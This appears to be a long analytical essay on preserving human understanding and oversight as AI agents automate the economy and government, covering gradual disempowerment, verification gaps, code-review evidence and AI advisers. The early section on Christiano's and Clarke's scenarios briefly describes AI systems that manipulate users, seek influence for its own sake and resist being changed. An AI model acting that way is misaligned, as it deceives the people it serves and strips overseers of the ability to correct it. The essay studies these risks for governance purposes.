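# Keeping human understanding of a highly automated society: AI advisers, legibility, audits and reserved decisions

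## What it means for people to stay in charge of an automated society

People stay in charge of an automated society as long as they can understand the systems that run its economy and government, and correct them when they go wrong. Researchers in AI governance distinguish this from keeping a single AI system under control. Even if a bank's lending system and a city's benefits system each work as intended, residents may have no way to find out why their lives are getting harder or who could change that.

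Software has made small decisions for decades, such as which product to recommend or how to route a parcel. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals by acting, whereas earlier systems answered questions or asked permission at each step. As agents take over more of the work, ministers, judges, company directors and voters may keep every formal power they have today, but the worry is that using those powers will stop making much difference. In one scenario in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation might fail, people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. The paper puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but a single number doesn't show which decisions people can still contest or who holds the influence, which may differ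 between a society where one ministry understands the automated systems and one where citizens do.

### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential early account of the problem in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He described a slower AI catastrophe than the usual picture of a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise, which he thought was probably wrong.

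Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the sort of society he wants, can't be done by trial and error in the same way, because there is no quick way to score the result. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper than effective control over resources. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores best, so it favours the goals that are easier to measure.

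People will try to harness this power by giving AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. When systems optimise hard enough for a proxy, it stops matching what people want. A law-enforcement system that has to reduce complaints can do so by suppressing them. Investors who want their money to do some good end up with advisers who manipulate them into believing that it has. For a while people notice such problems and fix them. But as the whole system grows more complex, fixing them gets harder, until people can no longer work out the fixes directly and leave that job, too, to trial and error against some measurable target. Eventually, millions of systems optimising for simple goals will together obstruct large attempts at repair.

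Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and he doubted that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In the second half of the essay, which concerns AI systems that come to seek influence for its own sake, he imagines leaders discovering that their authority is nominal, such as a general whose order has no effect.

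The essay is Christiano's forecast of what would happen if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend, and it is based on reasoning rather than data. It doesn't explain why people would not simply take the influence back, a gap that Clarke (2020) tried to fill in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*. One reason is competition. A police chief who knows that a cheap predictive algorithm is unfair may keep it because dropping it would worsen the department's crime figures. People who profit from a system will also lobby to protect it, and the measurable indicators will look good enough to make the harm debatable. In Clarke's account, these pressures delay a repair, and the loss of influence becomes permanent when society can no longer function without the systems or when the systems resist being changed.

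How much understanding people would lose is less settled than either text suggests. Commenting on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so a society that replaced workers with AI systems one at a time might stay about as intelligible as it is now. Another commenter replied that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke had in mind AI that replaces whole institutions, and suspected that competition would lead to this even if one-for-one replacement came first. Shah conceded that his argument was not strong. Much therefore depends on whether automated organisations keep the internal divisions that let outsiders understand how human organisations work.

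Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, notes that most people today could not explain what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse, but they trust that somebody can. He expects a world in which nobody can, and he does not regard even that as bad in itself. (Whether control needs understanding at all is a separate dispute.) But the less people can follow a system's reasons, the more they have to train it on outcomes, which amounts to doing what it recommends and seeing what happens. The job of catching bad behaviour by AI also passes mostly to other AI.

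### Institutions that need people

Christiano explains how automated systems drift but says less about why human institutions have served people tolerably well so far. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they have done so because they needed people. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as these stop depending on human work and thought, without any sudden seizure of power.

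People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because institutions can't run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the share of GDP that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so firms need people both as customers and as workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the open kind. Their best evidence is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar revenue. Such a state needs its citizens less, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in its politics. A state funded by taxes on AI profits could end up in much the same position.

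The argument also holds that firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people working without AI lose out to teams of people working with AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work drifts away from those values even though a person is still nominally doing it. Legislators may also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, and anyone reviewing the answers may need more AI to do so.

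Fixing a problem in one part of society can create a problem in another. Redistribution could make up for lost wages, but it would leave citizens living on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests even when every AI system follows its local instructions exactly.

*Position* (2025) makes a version of the argument and was published by the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper. The comparison with rentier states is suggestive, but no country has yet done without its people's labour, so nobody has observed what happens when people lose the influence their labour silently gives them.

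Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario more sharply as technologically determinist, because it contains only feedback that makes the risk worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that throughout history people have organised, resisted and changed the course of technology, acting on their interpretation of it as much as on its actual effects. This seems right as a criticism of any claim that disempowerment is the default path, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the problem. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, but he expected them to be badly aimed. Opponents can slow a trend they do not understand, but to correct it they have to know what to change. If people's interpretations influence events as strongly as Jedlička thinks, their accuracy matters even more.

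Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four kinds. The first is to measure the problem, for instance by tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can still follow it. The second is to limit AI influence through mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, or restrictions on AI ownership of assets, though they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The third is to strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, better forecasting tools, and a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be understandable enough for people to deal with law, science and public institutions on their own. The fourth, system-wide alignment,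 would keep a whole society of people and machines serving human interests. It is closer to a research programme than a policy, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing picture of what success would look like.

### Understanding, legibility, oversight and control

Discussions of these proposals often run several ideas together, so it helps to fix the terms.

Practical understanding of a system means being able to say why it produced a result, what would have changed that result, and what the system is likely to do next, well enough to correct the system. This requires less than a complete account of how the system works inside. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar standard for people who supervise AI, who can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation as long as they know enough to reduce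 the risk.

A system is legible if someone can explain its workings in terms that the people responsible for it, or affected by it, can follow. Legibility is a property of the system, so a clearly written tax code is legible even if nobody at the ministry has read it. Legibility makes understanding possible, but people still have to study the system to understand it.

Control is the power to change what a system does or to stop it. A train passenger who can reach the emergency brake has some control, but she doesn't know whether the noise under the floor is dangerous or whether stopping in the tunnel would be worse. An analyst may know exactly why a pension fund is heading for trouble but have no authority over it, so all he can do is write a memo. Sterz and colleagues call someone in his position a mere observer. They also describe an overseer whose stop button does not work, or whose employer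 ignores whatever the overseer does. This case is easier to miss because an organisation chart would show the overseer as having control.

Oversight means watching a system with the knowledge and authority to change or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a similar working definition. Overseers monitor and intervene, and to intervene they need enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. The paper warns that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility without the means. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that oversight stands outside the decision it watches over. A clerk who stamps every automated result takes part in the procedure but does not oversee it.

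Most of this work is about a single system. In one example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool flags possible bleeding on brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. Even this kind of oversight is harder with agents. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, there are structural limits on intervening in an agent's actions, whether live or afterward. People could set guardrails before deployment, but they would have to foresee what the agents will do, including to each other.

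### An invented city

In a hypothetical city, three agents, each run by a different organisation, affect the price of housing. The city's numbers are also invented.

The landlords' agent sets rents and tries to keep flats full at the highest rent tenants will pay. The banks' agent sets credit terms for buyers of rental buildings and lends more against a building when its rental income rises. The city's agent sets housing benefit so that poor tenants can keep up with the market.

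A new employer arrives and rents rise by 1%. The benefit agent increases its payments, tenants have more to spend, and rents rise by a further 0.5%. The credit agent lends more because rental income is higher, buyers pay more for buildings, and they need higher rents to service their loans, which adds another 0.4%. Each 1% increase therefore leads to 0.9% more in the next round and 0.81% in the round after that. The total rent increase is 1% / (1 − 0.9), or 10%. It would have been 2% with the benefit response alone and about 1.7% with the credit response alone.

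Residents complain, and each organisation opens its records. Every rent matched the going rate for similar flats, every loan was sound given the building's income, and every benefit payment followed the formula. These explanations are all true, but no single decision explains why a 1% shock became a 10% rise.

Each organisation can switch off its own agent, so control exists but is divided among them. Each agent is legible on its own, but the city lacks practical understanding of the three together. Someone who had it could tell the council that the two responses feed each other, that cutting the benefit response from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the total rise from 10% to 2.5%, and that without a change like this the next shock will grow in the same way. A researcher at the local university who worked this out would be in the analyst's position, while a mayor who froze benefits without understanding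 this would be like the passenger pulling the brake. This is an easy case, with three agents and fixed responses. A real city might have thousands of agents, and their responses would change whenever somebody retrained them.

There are three kinds of proposals for helping the mayor. An AI adviser explains, forecasts or recommends, but a person makes the decision. The mayor could ask one why rents are climbing. Legibility and audit rules would require the three organisations to run systems that people can understand and to allow audits, in which someone who doesn't run the systems examines them against stated criteria. Reserved decisions are those that a law or rule forbids leaving to an automated system. The council might reserve any change to the benefit formula.

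All three depend on human attention, which grows slowly if at all, while operators can copy an agent for the price of the computing power. What automated systems can do may therefore increasingly exceed what people are able to check, a difference known as the verification gap. Can any of them, or all three together, keep pace?

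## How to tell whether human checking keeps pace

Human checking keeps pace with automation as long as the share of consequential automated activity that people can check well enough to correct does not fall. Consequential activity means decisions like refusing a mortgage rather than choosing a font. Checking takes practical understanding, so a signature on an automated result counts only if the signer could have spotted a mistake and known what to do about it. Somebody must be able to do this, but it need not be the person affected or the minister in charge.

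### The arithmetic of falling behind

Suppose that automated output starts at the amount people can check and doubles every period T. If a tool makes checkers k times faster, they can keep up until time T × log2(k). After that, the share of output they can check is k / 2^(t/T), where t is the time since the start.

If output doubles every year and the tool makes checkers three times faster, people can no longer check everything after about 1.6 years. After three years output has grown eightfold and they can check 37.5% of it. After five years they can check about 9%. Making checkers ten times faster postpones the shortfall only to 3.3 years, and each further doubling of their speed or number delays it by another year.

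Deciding that less work needs checking has the same effect. If a ministry concludes that only one automated decision in ten deserves a person's attention, this is equivalent to having ten times as many checkers, and again gains the ministry 3.3 years. That may well be sensible, but if the important tenth grows as fast as everything else, the ministry will have to reduce the share it checks again.

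The share of output that people check holds steady only if checkers' productivity grows as fast as output. If output doubles every year and checkers' productivity doubles every two years, which would be remarkably fast for any profession, the checked share still halves every two years and falls to about 3% of its starting level after a decade. AI is the obvious candidate for raising productivity fast enough, because better models could also make better checking tools. This would work only if the people using the tools still understood what they were approving, and if the AI checkers did not make the same errors as the systems they check.

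The calculation is deliberately crude. Output may level off, and much of it may be repetitive. A million benefit payments that follow one formula need only a careful check of the formula and some sampling. The calculation applies only to activity that is new or varied enough to need separate checking, and nobody knows what fraction of future automated activity that will be.

### Why firms deploy work that nobody has checked

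The arithmetic takes the growth of output as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic model of why firms would let output run ahead of checking. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.)

The model ranks all tasks from the easiest to automate, at 0, to the hardest, at 1. Automating task i costs i / K, where K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge available to AI systems. A firm gives the task to an AI agent when this cost is below the human wage, w. The share of tasks done by agents is therefore w × K, up to a maximum of 1, and it grows as computing gets cheaper.

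Checking a task costs w × t / S, where t is the time until the results show whether the work was good. A compiler flags a programming error in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn whether a venture capital investment was good. Long delays make checking expensive even if reading the file takes an hour, because the checker stays answerable for the result until it is known. S is the checker's stock of experience, which lowers the cost because experienced people can often foresee how something will turn out. People check a task only if the cost is below B, the most the firm will pay for safety.

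The verification gap, which Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap, is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can understate how many tasks agents can do cheaply that nobody can afford to check. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, agents can cheaply do 60 and people can afford to check 50, with 40 tasks in both groups. The gap is 10, but there are 20 tasks that agents can do cheaply and nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues recognise this, attributing the danger to such tasks and using the gap as a rough gauge of it. If agents could cheaply do all 100 tasks, both figures would be 50.

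The gap also measures kinds of task, not the volume of work. In the formulas, a task that is easy to check stays easy however many agents perform it. Catalini and colleagues address volume separately. They point out that a manager who can judge one agent's work can't do the same for a hundred agents at once, so firms will have to ration their experts and check samples. The shortfall can therefore grow both when agents take on new kinds of work that are hard to check and when they do more of the work that is easy to check.

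A firm can profit from using an agent without checking its work when most of the harm from mistakes falls on others. Suppose an agent saves a company €100 per case. Its mistakes do €40 of harm per case on average, but only €10 of this falls on the company, and a check that would catch the mistakes costs €30. The company skips the check because it would spend €30 to avoid a €10 loss, although checking would leave society as a whole €10 better off. Delay makes this worse. In one of the paper's examples, a codebase passes all its tests but contains a hidden vulnerability, so the company gets the savings before the damage appears. Until then, a competitor that checked everything would have higher costs and no visible benefit.

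This explains why Catalini and colleagues expect expert checking to survive where liability or regulation is strict, as in medicine, finance and defence, and to disappear where harms are spread thinly over many people. In the example, a law that made the company pay for all €40 of harm would make the check worth buying. They also propose limiting output directly, so that a firm could deploy more agents only as its ability to check them improved. If the firm raised the share of work it checks from half to three quarters, it could run twice as many agents at the same risk. Such a limit would keep the checked share steady by restricting output, but someone would have to know how often unchecked work goes wrong, which is difficult to learn without checking it.

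### Where future checkers come from

Checkers learn by doing the kind of work they later check. A junior lawyer learns to spot unusual clauses by reading hundreds of contracts. If agents read the contracts instead, the firm saves money today but will have fewer people who can supervise the agents in fifteen years. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

In their model, experience grows with practice, whether on real work or in simulations, and fades at a constant rate, so it settles at the amount of practice divided by that rate. Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and experience fades by 10% a year. Experience then settles at 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If automation cuts routine work to a fifth of their time, experience eventually falls to 2 and checking costs two and a half times as much. But five years after the cut, experience is still 3.8, about three quarters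 of the old level, while the savings from automation began in the first month.

Simulated practice could make up the difference, much as it prepares pilots for engine failures they may never face. Catalini and colleagues are optimistic that AI can provide realistic exercises, but they concede that simulation can bring people only up to the current frontier of knowledge, because any task that can be simulated perfectly can also be automated. They also say that when experts correct an agent's work, their corrections become training data, which makes the next piece of expert work cheaper to automate.

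Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the decline could start earlier. People and firms have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so a student may avoid radiology because of what she thinks AI will do in ten years. Practice would then fall before automation arrives, whereas in the model it falls as a result of automation. Loss of skill among practising experts is a separate problem that would add to this one.

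Catalini and colleagues assume the two cost formulas, the wage, the checking budget, the growth of computing power, and the rule that automation reduces human practice. From these they derive that agents can eventually do every task, that the safely automated share can never exceed what people can afford to check, and that less practice leads to less experience, more expensive checking and a smaller checkable share. They also derive that stricter liability, more simulated practice and faster feedback would each increase that share. The derivations are sound, but the widening of the gap is largely assumed, because computing power lowers the cost of automation but does not appear in the formula for human checking.

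They do consider letting AI do the checking, which would make checking cheap too, but they assume a large penalty for errors that the AI worker and the AI checker share. The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on the size of that penalty, which is an empirical question.

The core model holds checkers' wages fixed, so a loss of experience makes checking more expensive. In an extension, expert wages rise faster than experience does, and the same formula then makes the most experienced checkers the most expensive to use. Firms might then be short of affordable checkers even where expertise is plentiful. The missing junior loop is therefore best treated as a plausible mechanism, not yet as a measured loss of the ability to check. It has some support from the evidence Catalini and colleagues cite of falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI.

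### A company that doubled its output

Software companies are a good source of real figures because they record almost everything. Developers propose changes to a program through pull requests, which colleagues can inspect, discuss and approve before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

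The company reached that point in ten months. Active developers submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled roughly 90% of pull requests as written by AI. To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reflects a company-wide rise that they could not attribute to any one cause. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

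Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at around half.

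These figures are close to what we would expect if each reviewer's capacity had stayed fixed. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests, so if each reviewer kept commenting at the old rate, the share of pull requests they commented on should have fallen from 39% to about 19%. It fell to 21%. The match may be partly luck, since a few very active reviewers do much of the reviewing, but it suggests that AI tools did little to increase how much code each reviewer could examine closely enough to comment on.

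Someone watching only the company's overall delays would have missed this. The slowest tenth of pull requests took 66 hours or more at the worst point in 2025, before waiting times improved. For pull requests that received a written human comment, however, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company had cleared the queue by letting more pull requests bypass it, partly through automatic approval.

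Human attention per change fell, at a company with unlimited spending on AI tools and every reason to want the experiment to succeed, but these figures don't establish whether checking kept pace. By the most generous count, people still looked at 68% of pull requests, and by a stricter one they commented on 21%. Neither is quite the right measure, because a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, or may leave a comment about spelling. The third of the work that no colleague reviewed may have been trivial, since He and colleagues did not grade pull requests by how much harm a mistake would do. The person who wrote a change may also have fully understood it before anyone else saw it.

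### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

Despite all this, the code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change that caused trouble, stayed flat or fell slightly. He et al. also found no clear difference in how many bug fixes developers had to open in the week or two after submitting AI-written changes, once they adjusted for these developers being busier in general.

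Automated review may be good enough. Before the surge, human reviewers already approved half of all pull requests without comment, and some of those approvals may have caught nothing. An AI reviewer that reads every line of every change might do better than a tired colleague who approves changes without reading them carefully. If so, the company lost little when human review fell, and its reviewers could spend their time on the few changes that needed them.

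But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to modify each month, may never lead to one. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but their share of pull requests stayed low because pull requests rose faster. More importantly, a program can run perfectly even when nobody on the staff can explain how it works. Poorer understanding might even reduce reverts, if developers patch around faults whose cause they can't find.

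He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence supports them, but they did not measure understanding, so it may still have fallen. A company could find out by randomly sending some changes to human reviewers and others only to AI, then asking its developers several months later to explain both sets, predict their behaviour and repair faults planted in them. If the developers did worse on the changes that only AI had reviewed, understanding had been lost despite the flat revert rate, whereas equal results would mean that human review had been adding little understanding.

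### What reviewers do instead

Code reviewers have less time, and many say they have also changed what they look for. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Of the roughly 320 who answered a question about this change, 71% agreed that they now focus more on higher-level concerns, such as whether a change has a sensible design and solves the right problem, and 14% disagreed.

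Reviewers can check more in the same hours by moving up a level, as when an editor who trusts the spellchecker spends the morning on the argument. But this raises k only once unless they can keep moving up, from lines of code to designs and from designs to whole systems. Each step also makes them more dependent on whatever checks the level below. Some interviewees had moved up because AI had dealt with the small errors, others because there was now too much work to read in detail.

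The survey gives little sign that the new methods have let reviewers catch up. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Newman and colleagues don't claim that the tools caused the difficulty. Most people who used AI for review thought it made their reviews better and faster. Both results can be true if the added work took more time than the tools saved.

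The survey responses also show signs of the missing junior loop, though in a different form than in the model. Respondents agreed by 62% to 19% that review now feels less like a chance to mentor the author, and by 50% to 28% that it has become less useful for learning new ways to write code. One senior reviewer complained of being a go-between for other people's AI systems. More respondents said that authors had become worse at explaining their own changes than said authors had become better. If neither the author nor the reviewer learns from a change, it is hard to see how the next generation of reviewers will gain the skills they need.

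Respondents were split, however, on the question closest to practical understanding: 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, a difference that could easily be chance. One interviewee hesitated to automate reviews fully because they were "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". These are self-reports from one company, only about 9% of the people invited took part, and people are poor judges of what they have stopped understanding. Even so, the answers count against the simple idea that less careful reading has already destroyed developers' understanding of their own product.

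The remedies that developers rated most helpful moved work back to the person who wrote the change. Developers wanted authors to explain what a change was for and to review it themselves, often with AI, before asking others to. Requiring this might be a cheaper way to increase the share of changes that gets checked than hiring reviewers, because authors already have some of the context. But it depends on authors having a reason to understand their changes, and several interviewees described targets and deadlines that rewarded getting changes approved.

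### Measuring it for a whole society

Cities and countries have nothing like software's log of pull requests. Researchers point out that even the standard measures of software productivity assume that people write the code. Software has the best records of any industry, but it still lacks a routine way to track what people have stopped examining, and public services, courts and credit markets are even less equipped to do so.

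Some national statistics are relevant to whether human checking keeps pace, but labour's share of national income, for example, doesn't measure how well people understand the economy. Most of a country's income could go to workers who follow instructions from systems they can't explain.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as an indicator. Anyone with the text could measure how long laws are, how often they refer to each other and how fast they change, though it is unclear whether any government tracks these things for this purpose. The measure would miss the most worrying case, in which the real rules sit in an automated system that no legislator has read. For example, a one-sentence law that lets a ministry's model set housing benefit would count as very simple. Conversely, a law may be long because it spells out every exception that citizens need to know about.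 Legislative complexity could serve as a warning sign if someone also counted how many decisions the law hands to automated systems.

A more direct approach would be to test the officials responsible for automated decisions. An inspector could draw a sample of consequential decisions, such as refused loans and changed benefits, giving more weight to those that could do the most harm. The officials would have to explain each result and predict what the system would do in a similar case, using their usual tools and time. The inspector would then run the similar case and compare the result with the prediction. If officials got 70 out of 100 predictions right one year and 50 the next, checking would not be keeping pace, whatever the system's error rate.

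In the invented city, every organisation could pass such a test and still miss the feedback between the three agents. So the test would need questions that cross the boundaries between organisations, such as what happens to rents if the city raises housing benefit by 5%. Nobody at the bank or the benefits office would be responsible for answering that, so the city would have to decide who should be.

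Newman and colleagues mention a measure from software called the "bus factor", the number of people who would have to leave before nobody understood some part of a program. A government could estimate the bus factor of its benefit formula, electricity market or tax system, counting only people who had recently explained or repaired it. A bus factor of two would be alarming even if the system were running smoothly, and it would probably show up years before any fall in performance. The count would also show whether the people who understand the system include public officials or only employees of the company that sold it.

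## AI advisers that explain complex systems

An AI adviser could help more people understand an automated system by doing most of the studying for them. An official with one free afternoon can't read the city's benefit formula, all its payment records and ten years of complaints, but she could question an AI system that has, and so could a tenant. Advisers would also improve along with AI, which any checking tool must do if people are to keep up. How much people understand afterwards would depend on the kind of help they ask for.

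### Explaining, forecasting, recommending and acting

A tenant whose rent has gone up could ask an AI system why the rent rose, what it will be next year, or whether she should sign a two-year lease now. She could also tell the system to negotiate the lease with the landlord's agent and sign it for her, which would make it her delegate.

Explanations, forecasts and recommendations all leave a tenant to decide how to respond to a rent increase, but they don't inform her equally well. With a correct explanation, she knows which of the landlord's reasons to dispute. A forecast lets her save up for the increase but gives her no grounds to object to it. She can follow a recommendation without learning anything, and if she follows every one for ten years, the adviser is effectively making her decisions.

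Many proposals combine these roles. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), an overview of tools that near-term AI could make possible, includes systems that would negotiate for each party through a neutral intermediary and find complicated deals in minutes. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend delegates that argue for people's interests. A good delegate might get the tenant a better lease than she could get herself, but she would know no more about the housing market than before. A society in which everyone had one might defend people's interests well and still have nobody who could explain how it worked. (Some people argue that handing decisions to trustworthy AI would be fine, which is a separate case.)

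### What the tools would do

Forethought, a research organisation, has published some of the most concrete descriptions of AI advisers. These design sketches explain how someone might build each tool and what could go wrong. The housing examples below are hypothetical.

Context notes already exist in a limited form. On the social network X, users can write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears with the post if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots have recently begun writing notes too, which need the same human approval. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending this to the whole internet. The system would write a short note on whatever page someone is reading, link to a longer report, and predict whether a broad range of readers would find the note helpful, so that it could appear before the ratings came in. A resident reading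 that greedy landlords caused the rent rise might see a note that housing benefit and bank lending rose in the same months. Forethought guesses that covering a tweet would cost one to ten cents, which is little for anything with thousands of readers. Requiring approval from across the political spectrum protects readers from partisan notes, but it could also block a correct explanation that one side dislikes.

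Reliability tracking would do something similar for people and organisations. The system would collect someone's past public statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources and the predictions with later events, and check whether the promises were kept on time. A voter could see that a housing minister gets her facts right but has promised the same 5,000 flats three times. When a statement is vague, Forethought suggests averaging the score over its plausible meanings. The system would also track who deletes old statements, to discourage cheating. Assessing one person might cost anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The hardest part may be getting people to trust the ratings, since anyone with a bad score has a reason to call the tool biased or build a rival.

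Provenance tracing is more useful for practical understanding because it shows what a conclusion depends on. It would break a document into claims, follow each one through its citations to the original data, and rate every link. An official might discover that five reports saying housing benefit has no effect on rents all rely on one old survey of another city. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that errors could accumulate when AI systems work on the output of other AI systems. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 82% of the time.

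Other tools are meant to help people anticipate events. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on strategic awareness, describes a forecasting system that would turn a vague question, such as "will housing get worse?", into precise ones, such as whether the median rent will exceed a third of the median income by 2028. It would look up similar past cases, estimate probabilities, and explain how the precise questions might differ from what the person meant. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters. However, their stated probabilities aren't consistently reliable, and past cases are least useful for some of the most important questions.

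Scenario planning would start from a situation and a proposed action. AI systems would play the main actors, another would act as a game master which determines what happens, and the simulation would run hundreds of times. The user would get the likely outcomes and the points at which a small change made a large difference. For example, a mayor could notice that freezing housing benefit works in most runs but fails whenever the banks change their lending rules. However, nobody can check a scenario about 2030 against real events until then, and running it hundreds of times doesn't help if the game master models banks wrongly in the same way every time.

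A reader with experience in strategic foresight raised a different objection in a comment on Forethought's newsletter, arguing that the main benefit of scenario planning often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, whether or not anyone reads the report. If a machine does the planning, officials may lose the skill and consider only the options it lists. The reply was that the tools should help people do more scenario planning themselves. The reader agreed with the aim but wondered whether an organisation short of time and money would spend the hours it saved on more planning. This is a serious worry for anyone who wants advisers to preserve human understanding, because the planning work that is easiest to automate may be what produces that understanding.

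Forethought also describes automating the analysis of public sources, which intelligence analysts and investigative journalists now do by hand. The system would combine a news story with company filings, organisational charts and past behaviour, then suggest several explanations for what someone did, with evidence for each. A tenant who read that the landlords' association supports higher housing benefit could immediately see how much of that benefit ends up with its members. But people often hide the most information in the situations where this analysis would be most useful, and wider use would give them more reason to be selective about what they reveal. In the invented city, public sources would probably miss the credit agent's part in the feedback, because the bank's lending records are private.

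Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a "deep briefing" system that would work like a chief of staff for individual decisions. It would ask the user about the decision, read her email and documents if she allows it, study who has a stake in the outcome, and produce a short brief with the main options and a confidence level for each point. She could expand any part or run the analysis again with different assumptions. Forethought wants people to use such briefs to decide for themselves, and warns that leaving decisions entirely to AI could contribute to gradual disempowerment. It also acknowledges that current AI models do worse the more a situation depends on its particular details. This is a problem for a mayor, for example, because standard cases rarely reach her.

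### An adviser for the invented city

In the invented city, a new employer pushed rents up by 1%, and the benefit and credit agents' responses turned this into a 10% rise. Suppose the mayor asks an adviser why rents rose.

The adviser first needs records from all three organisations. If the bank refuses to share its records, the adviser can still find the feedback between rents and benefits, but that feedback accounts for a rise of only 2%, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

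Even with all the records, the adviser still has to work out what caused what. Rents, loans and benefit payments all rose together, but they would also have done so if landlords had simply become greedier. So the adviser looks for times when one thing changed by itself. In one month, for example, a software fault delayed benefit increases while lending carried on as usual, and rents rose more slowly. From such differences, the adviser estimates that each 1% increase in rents leads to a further 0.5% increase through benefits and 0.4% through credit.

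The adviser then has to fit its answer on one page. It tells the mayor that the employer caused 10% of the increase, housing benefit 50% and bank lending 40%. This is correct as accounting, because one of the ten percentage points came from the employer, five came through benefits and four through credit.

The mayor wants to keep the next rise of this kind below 3%. From the summary, she concludes that abolishing the benefit response would remove five points and leave a rise of 5%, while reducing the response from 0.5 to 0.2 would leave 7%. Both are above her target, so she gives up on reforming the benefit. In fact, reducing the response to 0.2 would have brought the rise down to 2.5%, because when benefits push rents up less, the credit agent also has less to respond to. The summary's numbers were correct, but it left out this feedback, which she needed to know about to judge the reform.

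A "what if" question would have corrected this. The adviser could have run its full model with the benefit response lowered to 0.2 and answered 2.5%, but the summary gave her no reason to ask. The adviser would have done better to start with the effect of each available reform and give the shares of blame later.

She also needs to know how uncertain the estimates are. Suppose the estimate of the credit response could be off by 0.05 either way. The total rise from another 1% shock could then be anywhere from 6.7% to 20%, but with the lower benefit response it would be between 2.2% and 2.9%. So the adviser can't predict how bad the next shock would be without a reform, but it can be fairly sure that the reform would work, and an answer of "about 10%" would leave out both facts.

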